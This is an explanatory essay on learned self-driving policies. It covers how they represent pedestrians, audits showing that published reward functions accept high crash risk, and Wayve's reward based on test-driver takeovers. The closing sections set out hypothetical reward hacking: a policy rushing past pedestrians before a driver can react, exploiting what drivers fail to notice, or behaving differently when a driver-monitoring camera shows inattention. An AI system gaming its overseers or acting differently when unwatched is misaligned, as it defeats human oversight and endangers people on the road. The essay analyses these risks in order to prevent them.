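# Learned driving policies and the risk that they treat people as threats

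## Driving policies and three ways they can represent a person

In a self-driving car, software does the steering, braking and accelerating. The driving policy is the part of that software that turns a description of the scene into those actions. Engineers used to write driving policies by hand as long lists of rules, but many now train a neural network instead. A trained policy responds to pedestrians and the people inside the car in whatever way its training favoured, even if nobody specified that response. The safety worry is that such a policy may come to treat a person as an obstacle, an opponent or a source of lost points.

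### From sensors to motion

The older design is a chain of modules. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) feed a perception module, which finds and classifies objects and estimates their positions and speeds. A prediction module forecasts where each object will be over the next several seconds. A planning module, which contains the driving policy, picks a path and a speed, and a control module converts the plan into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes this as the dominant design for more than two decades.

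The chain loses information when one module passes its output to the next. Perception usually reduces a pedestrian to a three-dimensional box, and Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of End-to-End Driving*, point out that later modules cannot recover anything the box leaves out. If the box doesn't record where the pedestrian is looking, the planner can't use that information. They also give the example of a ball that rolls into the road. On a residential street a child may run after it, so the car should slow down, while on a motorway sudden braking may cause a rear-end collision. The chain can get both right only if engineers anticipate the ball, with one group adding "ball" to the list of detectable objects and another giving balls a different penalty on each kind of road.

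End-to-end systems treat the whole route from sensors to motion as one learning problem, but their designs vary widely. As Guan, Liu and colleagues explain in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), the term in its narrowest sense means turning camera images into steering commands, but many influential systems keep maps, object lists or forecasts inside the network and train all of them towards the final driving behaviour. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) notes that other methods omit the perception and prediction steps altogether.

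Commercial systems vary too. Nebot and Berrio Perez report that in 2024 version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code with a single network. The robotaxi company Waymo runs a hybrid. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a learned decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's own trajectories, and a separate onboard layer that checks those trajectories. Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, argued in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that competitors' reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks. He has a commercial interest in that argument, and Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* finds that the two companies' designs have much in common.

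### Copying drivers and collecting points

Imitation learning trains a policy to copy recorded human driving, so that the network steers and brakes as the person did in the same scene. Its known weakness is distribution shift. The network's small mistakes can lead it into situations that human drivers rarely get into, so the recordings contain few examples of how to get out of them.

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error, usually in a simulator, to collect as much reward as possible. A reward function is the rule that adds or subtracts points for what happens. Di, Dawid and Muehlheusser, in *When Engineering Meets Economics*, describe imitation as behaviour-based and reinforcement as outcome-based. With reinforcement, programmers specify the score and accept whatever sequence of decisions optimises it, including sequences they didn't expect. Developers often use the two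 methods in sequence. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe training first by imitation, which produces something like a competent human driver, and then by reinforcement on rare and dangerous situations. Waymo also reports that it trains its driving software by reinforcement in simulation. Guan and colleagues judge that reinforcement has been less dominant than imitation in the research literature.

A policy that only chased the next point would drive badly, so training looks further ahead. If r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive moments, the return is

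G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The expected return is the average of G over everything that might happen from now on. Many methods estimate this quantity for each available action and then take the action with the highest estimate.

For such a policy, a threat is anything that lowers its expected return, such as a red light. Treating something as a threat involves no emotion. A pedestrian near the road can be a threat in two ways, which favour opposite actions. The risk of a collision penalty favours braking, while the risk of delay favours getting past her before she steps out. A test driver, who supervises a car under test and can take control, is also a threat if the reward function deducts points for each takeover. Being a threat is not necessarily bad for the pedestrian, because without a penalty for hitting her,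 the reward function would give the policy no reason to stop.

### Someone at the kerb

The size of the threat depends on what the policy expects the person to do. For example, a car is travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h), 30 m from a crosswalk without a traffic light, and someone is standing at the kerb. The car covers 5 m in the half second it needs to respond, then another 10²/(2 × 4) = 12.5 m while braking at 4 m/s², so it needs 17.5 m to stop. It can therefore continue for 12.5 m, or 1.25 seconds, before it reaches the last point from which it can stop short of the crosswalk.

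#### A moving obstacle with a fixed path

The simplest forecast is the constant-velocity model, which repeats the person's last observed step. If she is standing still at the kerb, that step is zero, so the model predicts that she will stay there indefinitely, and the car passes her three seconds later at full speed. The forecast changes only once she moves. If she steps out while the car is at least 17.5 m away, it can stop in time. If it is 10 m away, it travels 5 m before the brakes act and reaches the crosswalk at √(100 − 2 × 4 × 5), or about 7.7 m/s (28 km/h). The model can also err in the other direction. If a person strides towards the kerb, it predicts that she will continue straight into the road, even if she means to stop at the kerb.

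This method looks crude but deserves to be taken seriously. Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues (2019), in *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction*, tested it on two datasets with 1,950 pedestrians on university campuses and in walking areas. Each method had to predict the next 4.8 seconds of movement from the previous 3.2 seconds. Constant velocity was off by 0.39 m on average, compared with 0.44 m and 0.45 m for two specialised neural networks. In one illustrated scene, its largest error was for a pedestrian who suddenly turned sharply. An average over ordinary walkers hides such errors, but they are the ones that matter at a kerb.

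Constant velocity does much worse on a different measure. *Pedestrian Motion Model Using Non-Parametric Trajectory Clustering and Discrete Transition Points* (2020) measured how often a forecast included the place where the pedestrian would end up. Constant-velocity forecasts included it 39% of the time, compared with 95% for a model with learned points where people change course. Robot planners still use constant velocity. For example, the planner in *MPPI Planning with Gaussian-Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* (2026) applies it to pedestrians on straight paths.

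#### An adversary who may do the worst thing possible

A policy can instead assume that the person will do whatever is worst for the car, and choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad. While she is at the kerb, the car must therefore always be able to stop before the crosswalk. It can hold its speed for 1.25 seconds before it has to brake, and it stops at the line. It stays there for as long as she stays at the kerb, even if she is only waiting for a bus.

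A driver who had to allow for the extreme worst case could not drive at all, argue Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They worked at Mobileye, a company that develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems, and their answer, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, limits the worst case to what one may reasonably expect. For a car that has to stop before a fixed point, their safe distance is

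d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b)

with v the speed, ρ the delay, b the braking and a the most the car might accelerate during the delay. If a is 2 m/s², the 17.5 m in the kerb example grows to about 20.4 m, and the brakes have to come on just under a second from now.

The scheme also limits how far a pedestrian is assumed to move. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume that a standing person could move in a straight line in any direction, but only for 50 cm, given a half-second delay and 2 m/s² of acceleration and braking. On a residential street, the car must be able to keep out of a circle of that radius around her. If the same person stands at a zebra crossing with a red light against her, the car may assume that she will stay on the pavement and can drive at normal speed. It must brake if she enters the road while it still has its safe distance, but if she enters later and it hits her, the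 car is not responsible under the scheme. The caution required of the car therefore depends on who has the right of way, even when her position and movement are the same.

#### Someone with goals who reacts to the car

People at kerbs usually want to get somewhere, and they watch the traffic. *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation* (2022) simulates a pedestrian with one force pulling her towards her destination and another pushing her away from the car. The planner in *PORCA* (2018) treats each pedestrian's intention as hidden, so it keeps a probability for each possible intention and updates these as the person moves. Three times a second, it searches through possible futures and sets the car's speed. This is more work than using a fixed forecast because what the person does now depends partly on how the car moves. *Pixel State Value Network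 for Combined Prediction and Planning in Interactive Environments* (2023) notes that the chain design often neglects this influence. *Efficient Speed Planning for Autonomous Driving in Dynamic Environment* (2022) adds that separating prediction from planning becomes impractical once the motions depend on each other.

A model like this has no single braking point for a pedestrian at the kerb. Suppose the policy estimates a 60% chance that she wants to cross, and a 10% chance that a person who wants to cross will step out too late for the car to stop if it holds its speed. The risk of hitting her is then 6%. Suppose also, for illustration, that the penalty is 100 points for a collision and 2 for a stop. Holding speed then carries an average penalty of 6 points, compared with 2 for stopping, so the car should brake. Starting at once also helps, because braking from 30 m takes only 2 m/s², half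 the force, and an early, visible slowdown may lead her to cross while there is plenty of room.

If the model instead estimates that only one in a hundred people would step out late, the risk falls to 0.6%, the expected penalty for holding speed falls to 0.6 points, and the car drives on. A reactive model can therefore make a car drive more considerately than a fixed-path model would, or less considerately than a worst-case model would. If the policy has learned that people step back from fast cars, it may rely on them to do so.

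### Models of people that nobody wrote

A network can learn one of these representations from its training data without an engineer choosing it. A study by Schöller and colleagues illustrates this by accident. They trained networks on four scenes and tested them on a fifth, using only coordinates as input. In the scene called Hotel, most people walked up and down the image, while in the other scenes most walked across it. A simple network trained on the other scenes was off by 1.59 m on Hotel, compared with 0.27 m for a constant-velocity model. The researchers attribute this to the networks having learned a rule about where people walk from the training scenes, even without any information about the surroundings.

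There is a theoretical argument too. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can pursue many different goals, each made up of as many as n steps, and that succeeds at each with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. They offer it either-or choices between goals. Each choice carries information about which goal is more likely to succeed, and from enough choices one can work out the probability P that a given action leads to a given result, with an error of at most

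√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

A model of the world can thus be recovered from the policy alone, even if no one built one in. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the proof to agents that see only part of their surroundings and to agents that act partly at random.

The theorem gives a reason to expect some model of people inside a capable driving policy, but little assurance that the model is right about rare cases. With n = 50 and δ = 0.1, the error bound for an event with a probability of 50% is about 0.11, which is informative. For an event with a probability of 1%, such as a rare late step off the kerb, the bound is about 0.02, twice the event's probability. The agent may therefore have almost no information about the event and still meet the theorem's conditions. Agents that look only one step ahead need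 not contain a recoverable model at all. The theorem also assumes that every state of the world is reachable from every other, which is false on any street where a car can kill someone, because a death cannot be undone.

The kind of model a policy learns probably depends on how people behave in its training. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the traffic in replayed recordings as "completely indifferent to your actions". A policy trained only on replays encounters pedestrians who follow the same path whatever the car does, as in the fixed-path model. Simulated pedestrians who always lunge at the car would teach something closer to the adversary model. In self-play, copies of the policy drive the other road users, which exposes it to another kind of behaviour.

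### Not seen, mispredicted or underweighted

Suppose the car in the kerb example hits her. Perception may have missed her, so the policy's input showed an empty kerb. Or perception may have detected her, but the forecast put the risk at 0.6% when it was really 6%. Or the car may have detected her and forecast the 6% correctly, but its reward function set the penalty for a collision at 20 points instead of 100. The car then drives on because the expected penalty for holding speed is only 1.2 points, less than the 2 points for stopping. Some published reward functions have this last kind of flaw.

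All three failures end in the same collision, but they need different repairs. Better sensors help when the car doesn't detect a person, more realistic pedestrians in training help when it forecasts badly, and a new reward function is needed when the current one gives the person too little weight. A heavy penalty can make up for a poor forecast. With a penalty of 1,000 points, even the mistaken 0.6% risk comes to 6 points and the car brakes, though it would also stop for nearly everyone who stands near a road. The penalty can't make up for a failure to detect someone, because zero risk times any penalty is zero.

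Di and colleagues divide braking for pedestrians into two parts. Sensors detect the person, and the planner stops the car when somebody is in the crosswalk. This division has no place for errors in predicting what a person will do, such as whether the woman at the kerb will step into the crosswalk. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also distinguish only sensing errors from planning errors, but they explain why the difference matters for testing. Engineers can check sensing against recorded scenes for which they know the right answer. Recordings are much less useful for testing planning, because other people would have responded differently if the car had manoeuvred differently.

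Investigators' ability to tell these failures apart after a crash depends on the system's design. Tampuu and colleagues note that in a chain of modules, investigators can usually trace an error to its source, such as a missed detection. In a network with few intermediate outputs, this can be difficult or even impossible. A hybrid that also outputs its detected objects and forecasts, as Waymo says its own does, gives investigators more to examine.

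## What published reward functions say about hitting someone

Whether the car in the kerb example brakes depends partly on the penalty for a collision. Researchers who train driving policies by reinforcement learning choose this penalty and often publish it. In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) audited 19 such publications and found flaws in nearly every reward function they could test.

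Knox and colleagues, who came mainly from the engineering company Bosch and the University of Texas at Austin, released a first version of their paper in April 2021. The publications they examined date from 2017 to 2020. They included every paper on the subject that they could find at leading robotics and machine-learning venues, plus several from venues devoted to driving. They picked ten arbitrarily for close study. Only one of the ten fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending a drive, so they wrote to the authors for details. The sample contains only research publications, so it can't show what rewards companies use in commercial cars.

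The audit consists of eight checks. Three test whether a reward function gives points for driving style, whether it ranks drives as people would, and how much crash risk it allows. The other five cover loopholes, missing outcomes, outcomes counted twice, tuning by trial and error, and incomplete descriptions.

### Points for driving style

Reward shaping gives a policy points for behaviour that usually helps, such as keeping to the middle of the lane, on top of the points for the designer's actual goal, such as arriving safely. It speeds up learning because the policy gets feedback at every moment instead of only at the end of a drive. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 publications used it, and thought two more arguably did. Some gave points for overtaking, and others took points away for changing lanes or for not steering straight ahead.

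Rules of thumb like these can make a pedestrian less safe. A careful driver may move over a lane when someone beside the road is behaving unpredictably, but a penalty for lane changes discourages a policy from doing the same.

Some shaping methods add points in a way that provably leaves the best policy unchanged, but they require the designer to write down the true reward separately. Eight of the ten closely studied papers used shaping, and none of them separated out the true reward or offered such a guarantee. Only one discussed a bad side effect. Its simulated racing cars failed to take the best line, partly because they earned more by staying in the middle of the track.

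### Crashing halfway or never setting out

Knox and colleagues used the ten reward functions to compare a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Almost anyone would prefer the car that stays parked, but seven of the nine reward functions for which they could estimate scores gave the crash the higher score. They couldn't estimate scores for the tenth because collisions were apparently impossible in that paper's simulation.

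The estimates below are rounded and ignore discounting. LeTS-Drive and CIRL are driving systems, and CARLA is a widely used driving simulator whose creators published a reward function with it.

| Reward function | Crash halfway | Never move | Arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeTS-Drive, among crowds | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |
| Junctions with blocked views | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Roundabout | 602 | −50 | 1,225 |
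| CARLA, town | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| CIRL, town | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Two-level planner, town | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| Camera-based system, town | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Motorway | 674 | 0 | 1,358 |
| Racing game | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |

(For LeTS-Drive's crash, the audit's appendix has −515.71, which leaves out the part of the penalty that depends on speed. The full formula gives about −2,342, and this value reproduces the audit's published result.)

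All seven failures happen because the functions reward speed, distance or good driving at every moment, so a car that crashes halfway has already collected about half the points for the trip. The roundabout reward gives up to 5 points every tenth of a second and deducts 10 for a collision, so a fifth of a second of good driving can offset the penalty.

A policy that can finish the trip safely still scores higher by doing so than by crashing. In all seven cases, arriving scores at least about twice as much as crashing, and a crash usually ends the simulated drive, so the policy also loses whatever it would have earned afterwards. The faulty ranking matters when the only safe choice is to stand still for a long time. Knox and colleagues also warn against judging the racing game by the standards of real roads.

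### How much crash risk a reward function accepts

Only the LeTS-Drive and junction rewards rank the crash below the parked car. For these it makes sense to ask how likely a crash would have to be before staying parked scored better than driving. Let q be the probability that a drive ends in a crash halfway. The average score for setting out is then

(1 − q) × G(arrive) + q × G(crash)

where G is the total score of a drive. Staying parked scores G(idle) for certain. The two are equal when

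q = (G(arrive) − G(idle)) / (G(arrive) − G(crash)).

Knox and colleagues call this the indifference point, but express it as the probability of success, 1 − q. If the real crash risk is below q, driving scores better than staying parked.

In an invented example, arriving scores 20, staying parked −5 and crashing −105. Then q = 25/125, or 20%, so driving scores better on average than staying parked even if nearly one trip in five ends in a crash. The designer would have to lower the crash score to −2,480 to bring q down to 1%, and to about −25 million to bring it down to one in a million.

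To compare reward functions with human drivers, the audit converts q into a distance. For every crash there are (1 − q)/q completed trips, plus the half trip that ended in the crash, so the distance per crash is

((1 − q)/q + ½) × trip length.

With trips of 2 km, the invented example gives 9 km per crash.

The two real reward functions are not much better. The junction reward breaks even at a crash risk of 16.5%, about one trip in six, which is one crash every 0.11 km because its trips are only about 20 m long. LeTS-Drive breaks even at 3.8%, or about 1 km per crash. Knox and colleagues compared these figures with the crash rate of American drivers aged 16 and 17, who crash more often per kilometre than any other age group, and multiplied that rate by 37 to estimate how the teenagers would drive when drunk. None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than the drunk teenagers'.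 Even LeTS-Drive's, the strictest, would score driving above not driving for a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as they did.

That comparison is rough because LeTS-Drive steers through a crowd at about walking pace on trips of 40 m, where it meets far more people per kilometre than a driver on an ordinary road does. The human figures also count only collisions reported to the police. These differences might explain part of the 2,000-fold gap, but probably not most of it. Leaving out discounting matters less, since applying the junction paper's discount factor of 0.99 per step lowers the break-even risk from 16.5% to about 13%.

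### What a collision costs in seconds

A reward function that penalises both delay and collisions determines how much delay carries the same penalty as a collision. The junction reward deducts 0.05 points per second and 10 points for a collision, so a collision is penalised as much as 200 seconds of delay. LeTS-Drive deducts 1 point per second, and its collision penalty is 1,000 × (v² + 0.5), where v is the speed in metres per second. Hitting someone at 1.35 m/s, LeTS-Drive's average speed, is penalised as much as about 39 minutes of delay, and hitting someone at 5 m/s as much as about seven hours.

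A car using the junction reward loses 0.5 points if it waits ten seconds for the woman at the kerb to cross. If it hits her, it loses 10 points plus the 1 point for arriving, so driving on scores better on average whenever the risk of hitting her is below 0.5/11, or about 4.5%.

CIRL deducts 100 points for hitting a pedestrian or a vehicle and 50 for hitting something else, such as a tree. It also deducts 100 points for every tenth of a second that the car overlaps the pavement, so briefly putting one wheel over the kerb loses the car as many points as hitting a person. In CARLA's reward, the car loses 2 points for moving entirely onto the pavement, the same as for losing two metres of progress, and gets them back when it leaves.

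A larger penalty changes the rate, but any finite penalty still implies a rate. Knox and colleagues therefore suggest expressing all outcomes in money, which at least makes the rate explicit. For 2020, the US Department of Transportation put the value of a statistical life at $11.6 million, a price for reducing small risks of death spread over many people. If a passenger's time is worth $20 an hour (an assumed figure), ten seconds are worth about 5.6 cents. Even if only one collision in a hundred were fatal, saving those ten seconds would justify a collision risk of only about one in two million, whereas the junction reward accepts a risk of one in 22.

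### Outcomes that score nothing

If a reward function has no term for an outcome, that outcome can't change the score, however badly it harms someone. Knox and colleagues call these omitted outcomes missing attributes. They listed eight things that a driving reward should measure: progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the car, the passengers' experience and the effects on people and things outside the car. They judged that all ten of the reward functions they studied closely lacked at least one of these, though they describe this judgement as highly subjective.

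These omissions leave out much that matters to pedestrians. The junction reward covers only time, collisions and arrival. If a car passes 10 cm from a woman on a crosswalk and she has to jump back, the drive scores the same as one that leaves her two metres, provided the car arrives at the same time. The two-level planner's reward has a term for keeping a distance, but only from other vehicles. A policy may still learn to leave pedestrians some room, because close passes sometimes end in collisions, but these rewards give it no incentive to leave more than it needs to avoid contact, even if passing that close frightens people. None of the ten functions has a term for takeovers by a test driver, although other systems do learn from those.

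### Small penalties and hard limits

A defender of these reward functions could reply that a collision penalty is a tool for training a policy, so it should be judged by how the car drives afterwards and need not reflect the value of a life. Researchers do use penalties this way. All eight groups that told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards had adjusted them by trial and error until the policy drove acceptably. A small penalty also helps with training, because a beginner policy crashes constantly and may learn to stay parked instead of learning to drive if every crash is heavily penalized.

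Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen but think engineers can avoid it. Training can start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or the penalty can start small and grow to its full size as the driving improves. They also point out that a reward adjusted to suit one learning algorithm in one setting may have unknown effects in another. This seems right to me, but it assumes that a policy can learn from a penalty of the proper size.

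Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, argue that a large penalty for crashing can't by itself ensure that a learned policy is safe. Suppose that ordinary drives score between −1 and 1, that a crash scores −r, and that crashes happen with probability p. Crashes then lower the average score by pr. If pr is tiny, a policy can gain more from a few extra overtaking manoeuvres than it loses from extra crashes, so r has to be much larger than 1/p. But the variance of the score, which measures how widely it scatters from drive to drive, grows roughly as pr². They want p to be extremely small, for example one in a billion. If r is ten billion, the variance is then about 10¹¹, and estimating the average score to within one point would take around 100 billion simulated drives. The policy would need a billion drives on average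 to experience one crash.

Their solution is to take safety out of the reward. A learned part of the policy chooses what they call Desires: a target speed, a position across the lanes and, for each other vehicle, whether to give way, go first or keep clear. A planner with no learned parts then looks for the path that best fits these Desires without breaking any hard constraint, a limit that no amount of reward can outweigh. In their example, the path may not leave the roadway or come close to where another vehicle will be at about the same time.

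With a planner like this, a car could have a poor reward function and still drive safely, so failing the audit doesn't prove that a complete system is dangerous. But the constraints work only as well as the forecasts they rely on. If the woman is forecast to stay at the kerb when she is about to step out, a path straight past her satisfies the constraints. Somebody also has to set the minimum distance. A wider margin protects more people but delays more cars, so choosing it still means trading harm against time.

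The evidence from 2016 is also limited. The team tested the method on one simulated manoeuvre, in which cars from two sides merge across each other's path. Their stated constraints don't mention pedestrians. Because the software was proprietary, they call the result a demonstration rather than a reproducible experiment.

### Reward functions since the audit

Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found many of the same problems three years after the audit first appeared. The simplest safety term, still common, was a fixed penalty for any collision, which penalizes a slow bump as much as hitting a pedestrian at high speed. A few reward functions varied the penalty with the victim or the speed, but Knox and colleagues had already examined two of the review's examples, CIRL and LeTS-Drive. The reviewers knew of no leading reinforcement-learning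 system that used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. They also found no established way to validate a reward function apart from the audit's eight checks, which are hard to apply by hand to a task as complex as driving.

Most of the reviewed functions add up their terms. Abouelazm and colleagues object that this gives safety the same weight as progress, which isn't quite right, because the size of each penalty acts as a weight. LeTS-Drive's reward is also a plain sum, and a collision still outweighs half an hour of delay. The review's more useful proposals are to penalise risky situations before any contact, for example when a collision is close in time, and to rank the goals instead of adding them up. If safety strictly outranks progress, no amount of time saved can justify a collision. But moving always carries more risk than standing still, so a strict ranking could keep the car parked.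 One system in the review deals with this by setting a threshold for each goal, which somebody also has to choose by hand. Abouelazm and colleagues prefer Rulebooks, which rank driving rules by priority without using thresholds.

A newer reward function does have a term specifically for pedestrians. Asodia, Dagda and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning using Human-Aligned Reward Labeling for Autonomous Emergency Braking*, trained policies on recorded drives towards a crosswalk partly hidden by a parked vehicle. Their reward has a switch that depends on camera images. It looks for a pedestrian on the road, a crosswalk hidden by vehicles, or a pedestrian who has just disappeared from view. Leaving aside a small term for smoothness, the reward is

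- μv when the switch is off
- −ζv²/(d + ε) when it is on, with a further −η on contact

where v is the car's speed, d is the distance to the pedestrian and the Greek letters are positive constants. Once the switch is on, the car earns nothing for speed and loses more points the faster and closer it drives.

The simulated results give some support to the idea that a reward function alone doesn't determine how a car drives. Asodia and colleagues used the same reward with three learning algorithms and tested each policy on 100 drives with heavy pedestrian traffic and a fully hidden crosswalk. One policy hit someone or something in 3% of drives and ran out of time in 6%. Another had collisions in 9% and never ran out of time. The third had no collisions but ran out of time in 58% of drives, which resembles the overcaution early in training that keeps designers from setting large penalties.

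The switch did worse on real images. Asodia and colleagues compared it with one person's labels for 1,315 samples from a public driving dataset. The switch came on for only 28.9% of the 318 samples that the person had marked as unsafe. In one sample it missed a clearly visible pedestrian in the road, possibly because painted markings under the person's feet didn't count as road. In another sample it caught a pedestrian behind a road sign whom the annotator had overlooked. The researchers call the comparison inconclusive, since it relied on a single annotator and little data. But a miss matters a great deal with this formula, because when the switch is off, the car gets no penalty for hitting a pedestrian and still earns points for speed.

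## Test drivers whose takeovers train the car

None of the ten reward functions that Knox and colleagues studied closely takes takeovers into account, but in an early experiment by the British company Wayve, a takeover was almost the only thing that could reduce the car's reward. In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) rewarded a small electric car for the distance it covered before its test driver took over, and the car took a quarter of an hour to learn to follow a lane. They called this the first demonstration of deep reinforcement learning, which uses multi-layered neural networks, on a real car.

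A reward based on takeovers doesn't require a map or a list of traffic rules, because the test driver decides what counts as bad driving. But the car also learns from the driver's mistakes and habits, such as taking over whenever someone stands near the road.

### Following a lane

The car was a Renault Twizy, a 500 kg two-seater, with a single camera on its roof. The driving policy started from random settings. It received the camera image and the car's speed and steering angle, and chose a new steering angle and target speed. Engineers wrote the surrounding software by hand, including the part that returned control to the test driver.

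At each step the policy earned points for its forward speed, so its total for a drive was the distance covered. Each drive ended when the test driver took over or the car went faster than 10 km/h.

The learning algorithm, deep deterministic policy gradients, trains two networks. The critic estimates Q, the expected return from taking a given action in a given scene, and the actor learns to pick the action with the highest estimate. After each step, training moves the critic's estimate towards

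r + γ(1 − d) × Q(next scene, next action)

where r is the reward just earned, γ is the discount factor, and d is 1 if the drive has just ended and 0 otherwise. A takeover sets d to 1, which removes everything after r. Nobody has to choose a penalty for takeovers, because the policy simply loses all the points it would have earned later.

The actor also has to try actions that it wouldn't otherwise choose, so the software added random noise to its commands during training. Stronger noise lets the car explore more but makes its movements harder for the test driver to anticipate. After each takeover, the test driver spent about 10 seconds moving the car back to the middle of the lane, and the onboard computer spent about 25 seconds updating the networks.

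Kendall and colleagues compared two trained policies with two untrained ones on 250 m of private road:

| Policy | Training drives | Distance in training | Training time | Takeovers in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | – | – | – | 34 |
| Straight ahead at constant speed | – | – | – | 11 |
| Trained on raw images | 35 | 298.8 m | 37 min | 1 |
| Trained on compressed images | 11 | 195.5 m | 15 min | 0 |

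The best policy had driven less than the length of the road in total during training, averaging about 18 m per drive. Another network compressed each image before the policy used it, which made learning faster and more reliable. These are the best results for each method, so a repeat might not go as well.

The task involved no negotiation with traffic. When another driver wanted to use the road, the team stopped the drive and restored the policy to its state before that drive, so the encounter had no effect on training. The experiment shows that takeovers can teach a car to stay in its lane at low speed, but provides no evidence about how such a car would treat people outside it.

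### What the reward would teach about pedestrians

Although the experiment didn't test this, one can derive from its reward what a policy would learn if test drivers took over more often near pedestrians. Suppose the car covers 1 m per step and the discount factor is 0.99. If nobody ever takes over, the expected return is

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 m

so a takeover costs about 100 m of future driving. Suppose also, for illustration, that test drivers take over on 1% of empty stretches of road, but on 20% of stretches where someone is standing at the kerb. The expected loss is then 1 m on an empty stretch and 20 m on the other. When the woman at the kerb comes into view, the critic's estimate drops from about 99 m to about 80 m. She has become a threat to the policy's expected return, even though the reward function doesn't mention pedestrians and she may be in no danger.

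Training then favours whatever makes a takeover less likely, which depends on why test drivers take over. If they react to speed, slowing down may help, but driving a 20 m stretch at half speed also takes about 17 m of discounted distance off the score. If slowing down cuts the chance of a takeover from 20% to 2%, the slow pass is worth about 82 m and the fast one 80 m, so the policy slows down. If test drivers took over on only 15% of fast passes, the fast pass would be worth 85 m and the policy would keep its speed.

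If test drivers react to how close the car gets to a pedestrian, the policy does better to move over, which loses it no reward as long as it keeps its forward speed. But if the risk of a takeover depends mainly on how long the car is near the pedestrian, the policy does better to speed up. With a 1% chance of a takeover at each step, a 20-step pass has an 18% chance of a takeover. At twice the speed, the pass takes 10 steps and the chance is just under 10%. Wayve's speed limit would have restricted this, and test drivers would probably take over sooner if a car sped up next to a pedestrian. But they still need time to react, and the car could finish a quick enough pass before they did.

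The reward has no separate term for a collision. If the car hit someone, the test driver would take over, and the policy would lose the same 100 m as if the driver had braked in time. A developer who used takeovers as a reward near people would need to add a collision penalty, and its size would be hard to choose.

The real experiment used a discount factor of 0.9, so a takeover lost the policy the equivalent of ten steps of reward. That is one second of driving at ten steps per second, the rate in the system's diagram. A takeover five seconds ahead would have 0.5% of its full weight, compared with about 61% at a discount factor of 0.99. So Wayve's policy could hardly have learned to slow down for someone well ahead of it. The compressed images might also have left out a small, distant figure. Kendall and colleagues expected that compression without guidance about what matters in the scene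 wouldn't be enough for harder tasks.

They did notice a similar problem with turns. A policy with this reward may avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as right turns across oncoming traffic in the UK. They suggested making the reward depend on the route the car had been told to follow.

### Could the test driver become an opponent?

If a policy loses reward whenever someone interrupts it, it can gain by making interruptions rarer. It could do this by driving better, or by making the person less able or less willing to step in. To work against a test driver, it would need some information about what the driver was doing, such as images from a camera inside the car, and some of its actions would have to affect whether the driver took over.

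Wayve's policy received no images of the test driver. It also couldn't keep control of the car, because the automation switched off as soon as the test driver used the brake, throttle or steering wheel, flipped a switch, or pressed the emergency stop. With a discount factor of 0.9, a strategy whose benefits came more than a few seconds later would barely have raised the policy's score. Kendall and colleagues don't report the policy working against the test driver, but such behaviour had little chance to appear in a few short drives along a lane.

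A milder version of the problem can arise even if the policy has no information about the test driver. Suppose test drivers notice hard braking more readily than a slow drift towards a cyclist. Training on takeovers would favour the drift because it leads to fewer of them, even though it is more dangerous. This would be reward hacking rather than opposition, since the policy would only have adapted to what test drivers tend to miss. The risk would grow if developers gave the policy images from a driver-monitoring camera, because it could then learn to drive differently when the test driver looked away. Developers can reduce the risk by keeping those images out of the policy's input, or by using takeovers for something other than reward.

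### Sorting takeovers by cause

Wayve's team sorted takeovers by hand when it undid the drives that other road users had interrupted. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) automated the sorting in *DRARL*, starting with 2,843 takeovers from road tests of self-driving cars in Beijing and Guangzhou. They argue that training directly on recordings of takeovers often fails because the mistake may have happened well before the takeover, one recording is too little to learn from, and some test drivers take over for no particular reason.

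Their method looks for a road user who did something outside the policy's experience. A prediction network first learns how other road users moved during the policy's earlier training. For each road user in a recording, the network then generates 1,000 possible positions one second ahead. If those samples give the person's real position a probability below 0.01%, the software marks the moment as unfamiliar. It searches back from the takeover to the first unfamiliar moment and treats that moment as the start of the cause. If it finds none, it classes the takeover as casual and discards it.

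In one example, the network predicted that a pedestrian would give way to the car, but she sped up instead. The policy had learned from people who usually yielded, so it had the kind of reactive model that can make a car drive less considerately.

Zhou and colleagues then rebuilt such scenes in the CARLA simulator and let the policy practise in them. The simulator replays the recording up to a certain point, and then the road user responsible for the takeover starts to react to the car, with some random variation. The unexpected behaviour happens again in some practice drives but may not in others. The policy earns points for speed and progress and loses them for collisions. The takeover does not lower its score, because it is used only to select which scenes to practise. This removes both the incentive to avoid pedestrians merely because their presence predicts takeovers and the incentive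 to work against the test driver.

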